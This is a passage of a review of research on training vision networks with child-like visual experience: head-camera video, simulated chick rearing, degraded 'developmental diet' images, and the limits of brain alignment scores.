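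Sheybani and colleagues tested whether the early video helped because it was slower and simpler. They removed differences in speed by using single frames instead of clips, and differences in complexity by choosing frames from every age in which edges covered about 6% of the image. Each change made the gap between the natural and reverse orders much smaller, so the benefit seems to come largely from starting with slow and simple scenes.

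Two other training methods showed the same effect, although it was smaller, and longer training also made the order less important. The result may therefore not apply to large models, which train for far longer. None of the main tests involved naming everyday objects in photographs. The experiment also leaves out the blurred, low-contrast vision of real newborns, because a camera records a sharp picture whatever the child's age.

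The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Bambach and colleagues that found a clearer advantage for children's views than Orhan and Lake did. Toddlers and adults wore cameras in the same environment, and a network further trained on the toddlers' images classified objects better than one further trained on the adults' images. Toddlers bring things close to their faces, so objects were larger and stood out more in their images. The two results needn't conflict, because Bambach and colleagues recorded both groups in the same place, while the SAYCam and Ego4D wearers led different lives in different homes.

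### BabyView and prediction from two frames

*The BabyView dataset* (2024) introduced a larger and sharper video collection than SAYCam. The 2025 release has 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues used BabyView to train a new kind of model, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM).

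ZWM learns from pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame is a grid of 1,024 small patches. The network receives the whole first frame, $f_1$, but only a random 10% of the patches of the second, $f_2$, and has to predict the rest:

$$\hat{f}_2 = \Psi\left(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}}\right)$$

Here $\Psi$ is the network and $\hat{f}_2$ is its prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the real second frame, $\lVert f_2 - \hat{f}_2 \rVert^2$.

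Suppose the first frame shows a red cup on a table, and one of the visible patches in the second shows part of the rim slightly further left. About 100 patches are too few to show what the cup looks like, so the network has to get its appearance from the first frame, but they are enough to show that something has moved. To fill in the rest of the second frame correctly, the network has to move the whole cup to the left and leave the table where it is. It therefore learns which parts of a scene move together, without any object labels.

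After training, Aw and colleagues extract information from the model by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions with and without the change. To find the outline of an object such as a cup, they take a patch from it and place it a little to one side in the second frame, as if the cup had moved. The model predicts a frame in which the rest of the cup has moved too, and the pixels that moved give the outline. To track a point, they make a small change to the input at that point and find where the change appears in the prediction. To estimate depth, they track points between a left-eye and a right-eye image, since nearer things shift more between the two. None of these procedures needs labelled examples, which is why the model's name includes "zero-shot".

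Trained only on BabyView, the model was competitive with specialised systems that had learned from labels:

- **Motion:** it did about as well as the best trackers on real videos, and slightly worse on synthetic ones.
- **Depth:** it correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. It did about as well as systems that estimate depth from a single image, though it had two images to work with.
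- **Outlines:** it rivalled systems trained on COCO's labelled scenes, but not SAM2, which learned from a much larger set of human annotations.
- **Simple physics:** it scored close to 100% on most types of question about a hand moving one or two objects.

The physics test is fairly lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is, and the model is given the hand's final position. The test also doesn't cover object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, which is a classic test for infants.

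The team then trained the model on 132 hours of video from one child aged 9 to 30 months, and it did about as well on most tasks. Showing it the clips once in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within each day or shorter period, also made little difference. This is limited evidence against an effect of order, because the video starts after the slow early scenes that Sheybani and colleagues found most useful, and the team didn't try the reverse order.

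ZWM's success depends on both its training and the procedures used to extract answers from it. When Aw and colleagues replaced these procedures with a simple comparison of features, the model fell to roughly the level of other self-supervised models. It beat DINOv3 at motion and depth but not at outlines. Training that hid the same share of both frames also gave much worse results. The team suggests that evolution may have supplied the brain with something like these procedures, while the rest comes from experience. If so, a child's video is enough only for a learner that already has such procedures.

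The brain comparisons suggest that the model can learn from children's video without losing much. Aw and colleagues used linear encoding to predict human fMRI responses and recordings from monkeys. Training on BabyView instead of the model's usual collection lowered its best scores in the higher visual areas by about 2%. For V-JEPA2, another video model, scores fell by 10.4%. The more realistic video didn't improve either model's match to brain responses, though part of the loss may come from having less data, since the usual collections are much bigger.

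### Learning the names of things

Most of these results concern where things are and how they move. A model can outline a cup perfectly without grouping it with other cups. Aw and colleagues state that ZWM doesn't address how children learn named categories, and that other self-supervised models still do much worse when trained on children's video than on ImageNet. ZWM therefore doesn't by itself close the gap in object recognition that Orhan and Lake measured.

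Speech gives children another source of information about categories. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could learn from BabyView's video and speech together. One model, CLIP+, learned to match images with text, as CLIP does, and was also trained separately on images and on text. Another, based on LLaVA, learned to produce the words that went with an image. In the test, the models had to match words or sentences with pictures, and guessing would score 50%.

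| Training data | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on BabyView learned almost nothing about what words refer to. BabyView and the captioned photographs contained roughly similar amounts of data, so size is unlikely to be the main reason. A caption usually describes its photograph, but a parent holding a spoon may be talking about Grandma's visit. Lin and colleagues measured how well words matched images by using an existing CLIP model to compare real pairs with randomly shuffled ones. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the captioned photographs scored 0.916 and BabyView scored 0.012.

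They then mismatched some or all of the captions on purpose. CLIP+ fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, and to chance when all were. Even with most of the captions wrong, the model learned more words from the photograph collection than from BabyView.

Children learn words from this sort of experience anyway. Lin and colleagues suggest that children follow people's gaze and pointing, and connect words with things they saw a moment ago or are about to see. The models in their study had none of this help. An earlier model trained on 61 hours of video and speech from one SAYCam child learned some links between words and objects, but it is unclear how robust those links were.

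### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

S's 194 hours of video amount to about 16 days of waking life. If S can do something that a network trained on the video can't, the reason may be how the network learns or the thousands of hours that the camera missed. Head-camera studies can't separate these explanations, but controlled rearing can in principle, because researchers decide everything an animal sees from birth and can give a network much the same views. If the animal succeeds and the network fails, the network must lack something that the animal has from birth or uses when it learns.

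Babies can't be raised this way, but chicks can, because they walk on their first day and need no parent. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) found that after seeing only three views of the first object in their lives, 15 degrees apart, chicks can recognise it from new angles.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in white chambers with screens on two walls. The only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see (imprinting), so a trial in the second week was correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object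 than with a new one on the other screen. The objects were shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of which the chick had never seen. The chicks did well from both familiar and new viewpoints.

The team rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around it to collect 10,000 images for each of four rearing conditions. They trained convolutional networks on these images using five methods that don't require labels, then trained a final layer to distinguish the familiar object from the new one. The networks scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on viewpoints that weren't used to train the final layer (chance was 50%). Images of one object in an empty room were therefore enough for the networks to learn something useful, although deep networks are often thought to need millions of images.

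Part of the score came from the networks' design, however:

| Network | Before training | After training (best-performing method) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | about 80% |

The larger network did nearly as well before training as after it. A good score after controlled rearing therefore does not prove that most of the ability came from experience, either in networks or in chicks.

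The test also gave the networks help that the chicks didn't get. The final layer learned from labelled views of both objects in 11 of the 12 ranges, while the chicks had seen one object from one range and had no labels. When the final layer learned from only one range, all the networks did worse, though still better than chance.

Chicks' learning also depends on how views change over time. Pandey, Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks formed distorted impressions of objects that moved too fast, and failed at some tasks if the motion wasn't smooth. Networks that learned by linking successive views also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks, which is stronger evidence of similarity than a matching average score.

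Surface features also affect whether chicks recognise objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

### Many views of one object

Convolutional networks have an advantage in such a bare world because their design already assumes that nearby pixels are related. The same laboratory then studied transformers, which have to learn this from the data, in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) reports that transformers trained on simulated chick views also learned to recognise an object from new angles.

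The 2025 study tested whether such a model would also group new objects by shape. The test objects came in four shapes and four colours, and the team checked whether the model's features were more alike for objects of the same shape or of the same colour. Before training, the transformers grouped the objects by colour. Training made the features of frames from the same window of about 300 milliseconds more similar, and made them less similar to those of other frames. After training on video from adults' head cameras, all but the smallest transformer grouped the objects by shape.

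The same thing happened after training on 80,000 images from a virtual chick chamber with one rotating object. At the simulation's ten images per second, that is little more than two hours of looking. Pandey, Wood and Wood then took away parts of this experience to find out which parts mattered:

| Views in the chamber | Transformers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement, with head turns | shape, except the smallest | shape |
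| Same images in shuffled order | not shape | not shape |
| No head turns | partly shape | shape |
| Jumps from place to place | partly shape | shape |
| Jumps towards and away from the object only | partly shape | shape |
| Jumps from side to side only | mostly not shape | shape |

In the last condition, one transformer did learn shape. The team trained ten more copies of it, and four learned shape, compared with nine out of ten after free movement. Restricting the views therefore makes learning shape less reliable, but still possible.

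Pandey, Wood and Wood conclude that many different views, linked in time, produce shape perception, and that an animal gets these views just by moving around. This would help explain how a baby could learn after seeing so few cups. But the convolutional network learned shape even from restricted views, so the need for variety depends on the learner. The team thinks brains learn more like transformers, partly because other simulations found that transformers better matched the pattern of chicks' successes and failures. The question remains open, and researchers cannot move a real chick from one place to another without it seeing the views in between.

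The training method assumes that neighbouring frames show the same thing. Shuffling makes that false, so the failure after shuffling is less informative than it looks. Networks trained by other methods learn well from shuffled photographs, and the paper describes its ingredients as sufficient, not necessary.

Besides the visual experience of moving around, the models needed the training program to alter images at random, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. When the team tried each alteration separately on the adults' video, only removing the colour or varying it at random led to grouping by shape. Without any alterations, the transformers still grouped objects by colour, even after training on hours of real-life video. A plausible reason is that neighbouring frames are easy to match by colour unless something makes colour unreliable.

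The team found a more natural substitute by imitating the human eye, which sees colour best near the centre of gaze. When they filtered the video so that only a small central area kept its colour, all but the smallest transformer learned to group objects by shape. The models didn't learn this when the coloured area was large, although a more realistic artificial retina worked with a larger area too. This part of the study used a model of a human retina and video from adults, so it doesn't explain how chicks group objects by shape. The test also compares shape only with colour, so it provides little evidence about the preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues found in networks trained on ImageNet.

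### From chicks to people

Even in these experiments, the chicks and the networks had only roughly equal experience. The virtual chick followed a programmed routine to cover as many views as possible, whereas a real chick moves freely, so the networks could have had better views than any single chick. The networks also went through the same images many times. Unlike a real chick, the virtual chick couldn't see its own wings or feet.

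Whether the results apply to people is harder to judge. Pandey, Lee and colleagues argue that birds and mammals have similar brain circuits for vision, although the circuits form clusters in birds and layers in mammals. Even if they are right, a chick has to follow its mother within hours of hatching, so evolution may have given it more innate visual ability than a human baby needs. Imprinting is also a special kind of learning about one object, and preferring that object to another is much simpler than recognising any cup as a cup.

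Human babies have poor eyesight at first and cannot move around by themselves for months, so the first views they learn from are quite unlike those of a chick walking around its chamber.

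## Training with blurred and low-contrast images first (2018 to 2026)

Head-camera video does not capture the blur, weak contrast and faint colour of a newborn's vision. Since 2018, several groups have added these limits to training images to test whether starting with degraded images makes a network better at recognising objects.

### Children who missed the blurry stage

The idea came from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Some have lasting trouble with faces after surgery. According to *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), these children can tell faces apart by their individual features but miss changes in how the features are arranged.

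In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that these children's vision had been too sharp at the start. Their eyes had kept maturing behind the cataracts, so their first clear images were sharper than any newborn's. A typical baby can't see fine detail and has to learn from large-scale structure, which may teach the brain to combine information across wide areas. The team trained networks on faces and found that networks shown blurred pictures first combined information over larger parts of the image. A later study extended the argument to colour, finding that children whose sight began with mature colour vision did markedly worse on grey pictures than on coloured ones.

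The children's difficulties could instead have come from spending their first months or years with hardly any useful vision, however sharp their sight was afterwards. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* reports that people born without working cones, the cells in the eye that provide colour and fine detail, did about as well on high-level visual tasks as sighted people tested in dim light. Lifelong poor acuity evidently doesn't prevent such skills from developing. But these people had neither a long period without vision nor sharp sight at the start, so the result fits both explanations.

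Later simulations combined blur with a lack of colour. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, found that a network trained this way relied more on overall shape. Neuroscience News' *Blurry Beginnings Shape Brain's Visual Pathways* reports that some units came to resemble cells in the magnocellular pathway, which carries coarse, colourless information from the eye, while others came to resemble cells in the parvocellular pathway, which carries colour and detail.

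### Blur and noise throughout life

People also experience blur and other poor viewing conditions long after infancy. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong have studied whether networks become more robust when their training includes such conditions, not necessarily at the start.

*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) found that standard networks, unlike people, had unusual trouble with noise that changes every pixel independently, like static on an old television. They coped better with noise in which neighbouring pixels change together. After training on noisy pictures, the networks could predict, image by image, how much noise a person could tolerate and still recognise the object. They also matched human brain activity better than standard networks did.

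In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), Jang and Tong found that networks trained with blurred images were better than standard ones at predicting how the early visual areas of monkeys and people respond to clear images. The advantage extended to pictures unlike those in training, such as objects hidden in noise. They described the earlier evidence that blurry experience makes vision robust as mixed.

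Some of the mixed evidence came from Jang and Tong's own 2021 study, which trained networks on images that gradually changed from blurry to clear. Networks trained to recognise faces stayed robust to blur, but networks trained to recognise objects lost that robustness as the images sharpened. Jang and Tong concluded that an infant's blurry vision isn't enough to explain why adults can recognise blurred objects.

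In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Tong and Jang (2026) propose more broadly that human vision is robust because people often meet difficult viewing conditions and learn from them. Networks trained under similar conditions should, they argue, become more robust and more like people. They suggest that blur may increase sensitivity to overall shape and reduce reliance on local texture.

Experiments can distinguish this idea from Vogelsang and colleagues' proposal. If starting with poor vision is what helps, degraded images should help more at the beginning of training than scattered throughout it. Scattering the images should also work well if people learn from frequent encounters with difficulty.

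### The developmental visual diet

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, simulated visual development from birth to age 25 in much more detail. They collected measurements of human visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision across those ages and fitted a smooth curve to each. During training, a program assigns the network an age and filters its images to match human vision at that age. Testing always uses sharp images.

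The first filter blurs the image. Eye doctors express acuity as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 600. For an image $w$ pixels wide and acuity $x$, the standard deviation of the blur, in pixels, is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about 9.0 pixels at 20/600, 1.5 at 20/100 and 0.3 at 20/20.

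The second filter removes weak contrast. A Fourier transform breaks the image into wave patterns, ranging from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes, and measures the power of each. The program deletes every pattern with less power than a threshold $T_t$, then reassembles the image. At age $t$ in months, the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda \rfloor, 1)}$$

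$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly it falls afterwards. The brackets around $t/\lambda$ mean rounding down. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 100$, if $C_t$ is 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. At 200 months, with an invented sensitivity of 0.9, the threshold is $0.0001 \times 0.1 / 2$, or five millionths, of the strongest pattern's power.

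The third filter mixes the colour image with a grey copy:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$$

where $S_t$ rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. At 0.25, for instance, each pixel is three parts grey and one part colour.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small version of ecoset with 280,000 images, and chose three for further work. DVD-S favours shape bias (the share of shape-based choices when shape and texture conflict), DVD-P favours accuracy, and DVD-B is a compromise between the two. Simulated age advances by one month per pass through the images in DVD-S, two in DVD-B and four in DVD-P. Training lasts 300 passes, so the DVD-S network reaches age 25 only at the end, while the DVD-B network reaches it after 150 passes and the DVD-P network after 75. Those two presumably train with adult vision for the remaining passes. The three variants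 also have different contrast settings.

### Shape bias on ecoset

The team applied the same settings to the full ecoset collection and trained ResNet-50 networks with these results:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 62.99% |
| DVD-P | 0.70 | 65.03% |
| DVD-B | 0.83 | about 58.7% |
| DVD-S | 0.90 | shown only in a chart |

DVD-P doubled the shape bias of standard training and was 2 points more accurate. DVD-B was about 4 points less accurate than standard training. DVD-S had a shape bias within the human range of about 0.88 to 0.96, higher than that of every ready-made model in the comparison, including some trained on far more images. DVD training also raised shape bias when the team used ImageNet, two self-supervised methods or any of eight other network designs.

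Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per network. The error ranges in the charts reflect differences between the 16 object categories in the test, not variation between runs. The jump in shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90 is too large to be explained by chance differences in starting weights, especially since it recurred across datasets and designs. The 2-point gain in accuracy is less certain. The team also used shape bias to choose the settings, so the networks' high scores on that test are partly the result of selection.

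DVD-B developed a strong shape bias at a simulated age of about 20 months in three separate runs. Lu and colleagues compare this with evidence that children prefer shape by about age two. But the 20 months represent ten passes through the images at two months per pass, a rate the team chose for its effect on accuracy and shape bias. At four months per pass, the tenth pass would correspond to 40 months.

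*Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks* (Mohapatra, 2026) gives another reason not to take simulated ages literally. Mohapatra put age-dependent filters in front of a small network that learned over a simulated first year. At the newborn stage, the network's features contained no usable information about where a toy was ($R^2 = 0.00$), but a network trained directly on the same filtered input accounted for 57% of the variation in the toy's position. A young visual system may therefore extract much less information from an image than it contains, and filtering the image can't reproduce that.

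### Contrast against blur

Earlier work had concentrated on blur. To find out which filter mattered, Lu and colleagues trained DVD-B networks with every combination of the three:

| Filters | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast had by far the largest effect. Each network was again trained only once, so the small gains from blur and colour may be due to chance. In another analysis, the standard network's shape bias averaged about 0.43 over training, higher than the score for blur alone.

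Lu and colleagues argue that coarse patterns help a network recognize shape only if they are strong, because strong patterns outline the object while weak ones add little more than a uniform texture. A contrast filter keeps only the strong patterns, whereas blur keeps both kinds. They also note that contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast filter affects training for longer.

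That difference in duration makes the comparison uneven. Most of the improvement in acuity comes early in life, and at two months per pass, the first year is over after six passes. The blur network then has hundreds of passes to learn about texture. The contrast filter may also remove a lot of fine detail, because fine patterns in ordinary photographs usually have much less power than broad ones. It could therefore act as a longer-lasting blur that spares the strongest edges. A fairer test would give both filters the same duration and adjust them to remove the same amount of detail.

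The result doesn't seem to depend on the abrupt cut-off. The team tried a gradual threshold, a version that weakened patterns without deleting them, and one that followed human sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns separately. All three produced similar shape bias.

### Damaged images and hidden shapes

DVD training also made networks more robust to damaged images. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of damage, including noise, rain, snow and heavy compression, each at five strengths. At the higher strengths, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor image quality, averaged over three runs. The results for rain and static are better evidence of robustness than those for blur, because DVD training includes blurred images but its filters don't imitate rain or static.

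The team also tried adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes calculated to make a network fail. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, accuracy rose from 11% with standard training to 39% with DVD-B. However, that attack was mild, changing each pixel by at most 0.001. The team also trained networks specifically to resist attacks, one of them on changes about 16 times as large.

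A harder test of shape perception uses scenes arranged to form the outline of something else, such as a medieval village whose streets and roofs make up a cat. People see these shapes easily. Lu and colleagues showed networks 6,874 such pictures and counted how often they named the hidden shape:

| Model | Hidden shape named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 14.32% |
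| GPT-4o | 15.17% |
| DVD-P | 16.43% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 16.72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% |
| DVD-S | 36.21% |

DVD-S did best but still missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes. It named the surrounding scene in 20% of cases, compared with about 60% for other models. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images rarely found a hidden outline despite its high shape bias, so this test is a useful addition to measuring shape bias.

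The comparison with chatbots is weaker. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked the chatbots to find the shape, but in the instruction they print, they only tell the model to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one of 1,000 labels. A chatbot that named the scene was following that instruction reasonably well. The chatbots are also from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

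### Adding time and removing the labels

The main DVD networks learned from labelled photographs, while a baby learns from a moving scene that nobody labels. Cai and colleagues, who presented their work at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026, trained networks without labels on video. Their programme, CATDiet, has three parts:

- **Colour:** images go from mostly grey to full colour in five stages.
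- **Acuity:** the blur falls from 4 pixels to none, also in five stages.
- **Time:** training makes the features of neighbouring video frames more alike, since they usually show the same object.

There is no contrast filter, which Lu and colleagues found most important. The blur is also milder. By their formula, a blur of 4 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide corresponds to an acuity of about 20/270, whereas they start at 20/600.

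The first experiments used CO3D, a collection of videos in which the camera circles a single object, with about 4,500 objects in ten categories. After training, the team added a final layer that learned the category names and tested it on new objects. They measured robustness by mean corruption error, which is a network's error on 15 kinds of damaged image as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15. Lower is better. For a ResNet trained with SimCLR, a method that matches altered copies of the same image, the results were:

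| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 68.5% | 84.8% |
| Acuity only | 55.8% | 86.9% |
| Time only | 60.9% | 86.2% |
| All three | 72.9% | 72.0% |

The three parts together did much better than any one alone. Cai and colleagues then built a longer programme, CombDiet, which uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training and ordinary augmentation, such as random cropping and recolouring, for the rest. CombDiet matches neighbouring frames throughout.

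They trained CombDiet on about 35,000 frames from the head camera of S, one of the SAYCam children, using two training methods and two network designs. On labelled frames from S's own video, it beat standard training in all four cases, by between 0.5 and 8.1 points. They also tested the networks on 15 ImageNet categories. On clean photographs, CombDiet was slightly better in two cases and slightly worse in two. On damaged ones, it had the lowest or nearly the lowest error every time:

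| Training method and network | CombDiet | Shuffled first phase | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 71.5% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| DINO, transformer | 70.3% | 77.5% | 70.2% |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.7% | 89.6% | 77.4% |

These are corruption errors averaged over three runs, so they are more reliable than most of the DVD comparisons. But standard training didn't match neighbouring frames, which may explain part of CombDiet's advantage.

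The evidence about shape is weaker than Cai and colleagues suggest. They describe CombDiet's shape bias as human-like, but the highest score was 45.1%. These scores aren't comparable with Lu and colleagues' because Cai and colleagues count any image on which at least one of three models chose the shape or texture. They also tested black silhouettes from three categories, where guessing would score 33%. CombDiet scored clearly higher than standard training with only one of the four networks (62.2% against 51.1%) and scored lower with another (41.1% against 54.4%).

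Models still often fail to recognise silhouettes. In September 2026, ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* reported on a study that found this weakness in more than 200 models. According to Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, toddlers recognised silhouettes of familiar things about as well as realistic pictures, and better than blurred ones. So children who learned from blurry images don't necessarily find them easy to recognise.

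CombDiet also helped networks judge which of two things in a picture was closer. With the SimCLR transformer, accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 64.4% after standard training. Cai and colleagues compare networks trained with CATDiet to infants at a "visual cliff", a glass-covered drop that babies learn to avoid. However, the test used three rendered views, which is too few to establish a similarity.

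### Order or variety

Both teams tested whether the order of the degraded images matters. Lu and colleagues shuffled the DVD-B schedule, so the network received the same levels of blur, contrast and colour at random times. In three runs, the natural order produced a consistently higher shape bias after the first 20 simulated months. Lu and colleagues show this difference only in a chart, but it is evidence that starting with degraded images increases shape bias more than degrading images at random times.

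The result may also depend on which images the network was trained on last. With the natural order, training ends on images of adult quality, much like the sharp test images. If the order is shuffled, some of the final images may be as poor as a newborn's vision, leaving the network less chance to readjust to sharp ones.

Cai and colleagues' colour experiment provides separate estimates of the effects of variety and order. Corruption error was 90.8% with full colour throughout, 87.3% with all the grey and coloured stages mixed at random, and 84.8% with the stages in their natural order, from grey to colour. Variety therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the improvement and order for 2.5. Reversing the order raised the error to 94.1%, which is worse than training in full colour throughout. However, this comparison has the same weakness as the shuffled DVD schedule, because the reversed version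 ends on nearly grey images.

CombDiet largely avoids the problem, since the natural and the shuffled versions both spend the last 70% of training on ordinary images. Shuffling was worse than standard training for all four networks, which suggests that CombDiet's benefit comes entirely from the order of the images, provided that order is the only difference between the two versions. It may not be, because Cai and colleagues describe the second phase of the shuffled version as ordinary training and don't mention matching neighbouring frames, which CombDiet continues to do. If they left the matching out, that could explain part of the difference. Some of the shuffled networks also seem to have failed to train properly. In a test with 50 categories of CO3D objects, the shuffled DINO transformer scored 16.8%, compared with about 80% for both CombDiet and standard training. Random blur doesn't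 normally lower accuracy that much, so the low score probably reflects a problem with the training method.

The experiments support Tong and Jang's view that varied, degraded images are useful in themselves. Showing them in the natural order probably helps too, but how much is uncertain. A better test would train two networks on the same degraded images, one in natural order and one in random order, then train both on identical sharp images, with every other setting the same. It should include objects as well as faces, because Jang and Tong's object networks quickly lost their robustness to blur.

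Early training on blurred images may not be the only way for models to learn to perceive shape. The transformers in Pandey and colleagues' simulated chick chambers came to group objects by shape instead of colour without a blurry early stage.

### Unusual viewpoints

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tested their networks on ObjectNet or any other natural change to unfamiliar viewpoints, although Cai and colleagues cite ObjectNet. CO3D shows objects from all sides, but the test views show new objects from the same range of angles as the training views, spaced in the same way. Jang and Tong's blur and noise experiments concern image quality, not pose.

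Robustness to blur or snow may not carry over to ObjectNet. Blur and snow hide detail but leave an object's outline mostly intact, while turning a chair upside down or photographing it from above changes the outline. A network that relies on the shape of an upright chair might do no better than one that relies on texture, and possibly worse, since wood grain looks much the same from any angle. However, DVD-S relied less on the surrounding scene in the hidden-shape test, which could help it recognize objects in unexpected rooms.

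Testing DVD networks on ObjectNet would be easy because Lu and colleagues have already trained them on ImageNet, which shares many classes with ObjectNet, and published their code. Some DVD variants are less accurate than standard networks on clean images, so the comparison should use both plain accuracy and effective robustness, which adjusts for such differences.

CombDiet may have more trouble because Cai and colleagues designed it mainly for video of a single large object near the centre of the frame. They call its value in cluttered first-person video an open question.

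## What brain alignment scores can and cannot show (2022 to 2026)

Researchers have used brain alignment scores to judge whether training on ecoset, children's video or noisy images makes a network more like the human visual system. The results are hard to interpret because ecoset's advantage over ImageNet depended on the choice of score, and the nine dissimilar networks that Storrs and colleagues compared all scored well after being fitted to brain data. Either training images matter little for a network's resemblance to the brain, or the scores are too lenient to detect the difference.

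### How a brittle network can score well

Most of the brain data come from clear, ordinary photographs. People in the Natural Scenes Dataset looked at pictures from COCO, and Mehrer and colleagues tested ecoset with 1,200 photographs from the ImageNet database. In such pictures cows usually stand on grass and cars on roads, so they are unlikely to reveal that a network would fail on a cow in a car park. Linear encoding also makes the comparison more lenient, because the fitting can put a large weight on any feature that happens to vary along with the brain's response.

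Imagine pictures that differ in only two features, the object (a cow or a car) and the background (grass or road). A site in a monkey's IT cortex responds to cows at a level of 10 and to cars at a level of 2, whatever is behind them. The network detects only grass, so its feature $g$ is 1 for grass and 0 for road. Fitting it to ordinary photographs gives $\hat{y} = 2 + 8g$:

| Picture | Brain response | Grass feature | Prediction |
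|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Car on road | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cow on road | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Car on grass | 2 | 1 | 10 |

If the photographs include only the first two kinds, the network predicts the site perfectly without any feature for cows. Testing it on new photographs from the same source wouldn't reveal this. RSA wouldn't either, because the network separates the cow pictures from the car pictures just as the brain does.

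In real photographs, objects don't always appear on their expected backgrounds, but the network can still predict the site's response well. If cows and cars are equally common and nine in ten of each appear on the expected background, grass correlates with the site's response at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The network then explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance, a higher share than Yamins and colleagues' best network explained in real IT recordings.

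Images with ObjectNet's controls would expose the grass detector. Assigning backgrounds at random, as the ObjectNet app did with rooms, would remove the correlation between object and background. Rotating objects at random would expose a network that recognises chairs by an upright back. An experimenter could record brain responses to such images and report the score separately for usual and unusual poses and places.

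### Bowers and colleagues' critique

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) make the general case against relying on brain alignment scores. They distinguish prediction-based experiments, which give a model one score over a varied set of images, from controlled experiments, which change one property of the images to test a hypothesis. They point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work quite differently.

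Simulations by Dujmović and colleagues illustrate how a network that relies on an artificial cue can still score well on brain alignment. The team took photographs from a monkey experiment and added a small patch of pixels whose position gave away the category. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely on the patch. When categories that evoked similar responses in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex had patches close together, the network's representational similarity analysis (RSA) score with IT matched that of networks pretrained on ImageNet and further trained on the unaltered pictures. Other arrangements lowered the score. According to unpublished work by the same group, the patches raised the linear encoding score wherever they were placed.

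That arrangement would not arise by accident, so the simulations show only that a network with the wrong strategy can get a good score, not whether ordinary networks get theirs this way. Bowers and colleagues consider it plausible that they do, because shape and texture are correlated in photographs, so a network's texture features could predict the brain's responses to shape.

Critics also object that the scores give little guidance on how to improve a model. Researchers can't tell from a gap below the noise ceiling whether to try more ecologically realistic training images, as Mehrer and colleagues did, or feedback connections like those in the brain. The scores can also be unstable. In 2022, Brain-Score's tests of IT used data from five studies, with three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. Scores on its two tests of V1 correlated at only 0.42 across models, and one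 small network scored 0.783 on the first and 0.245 on the second.

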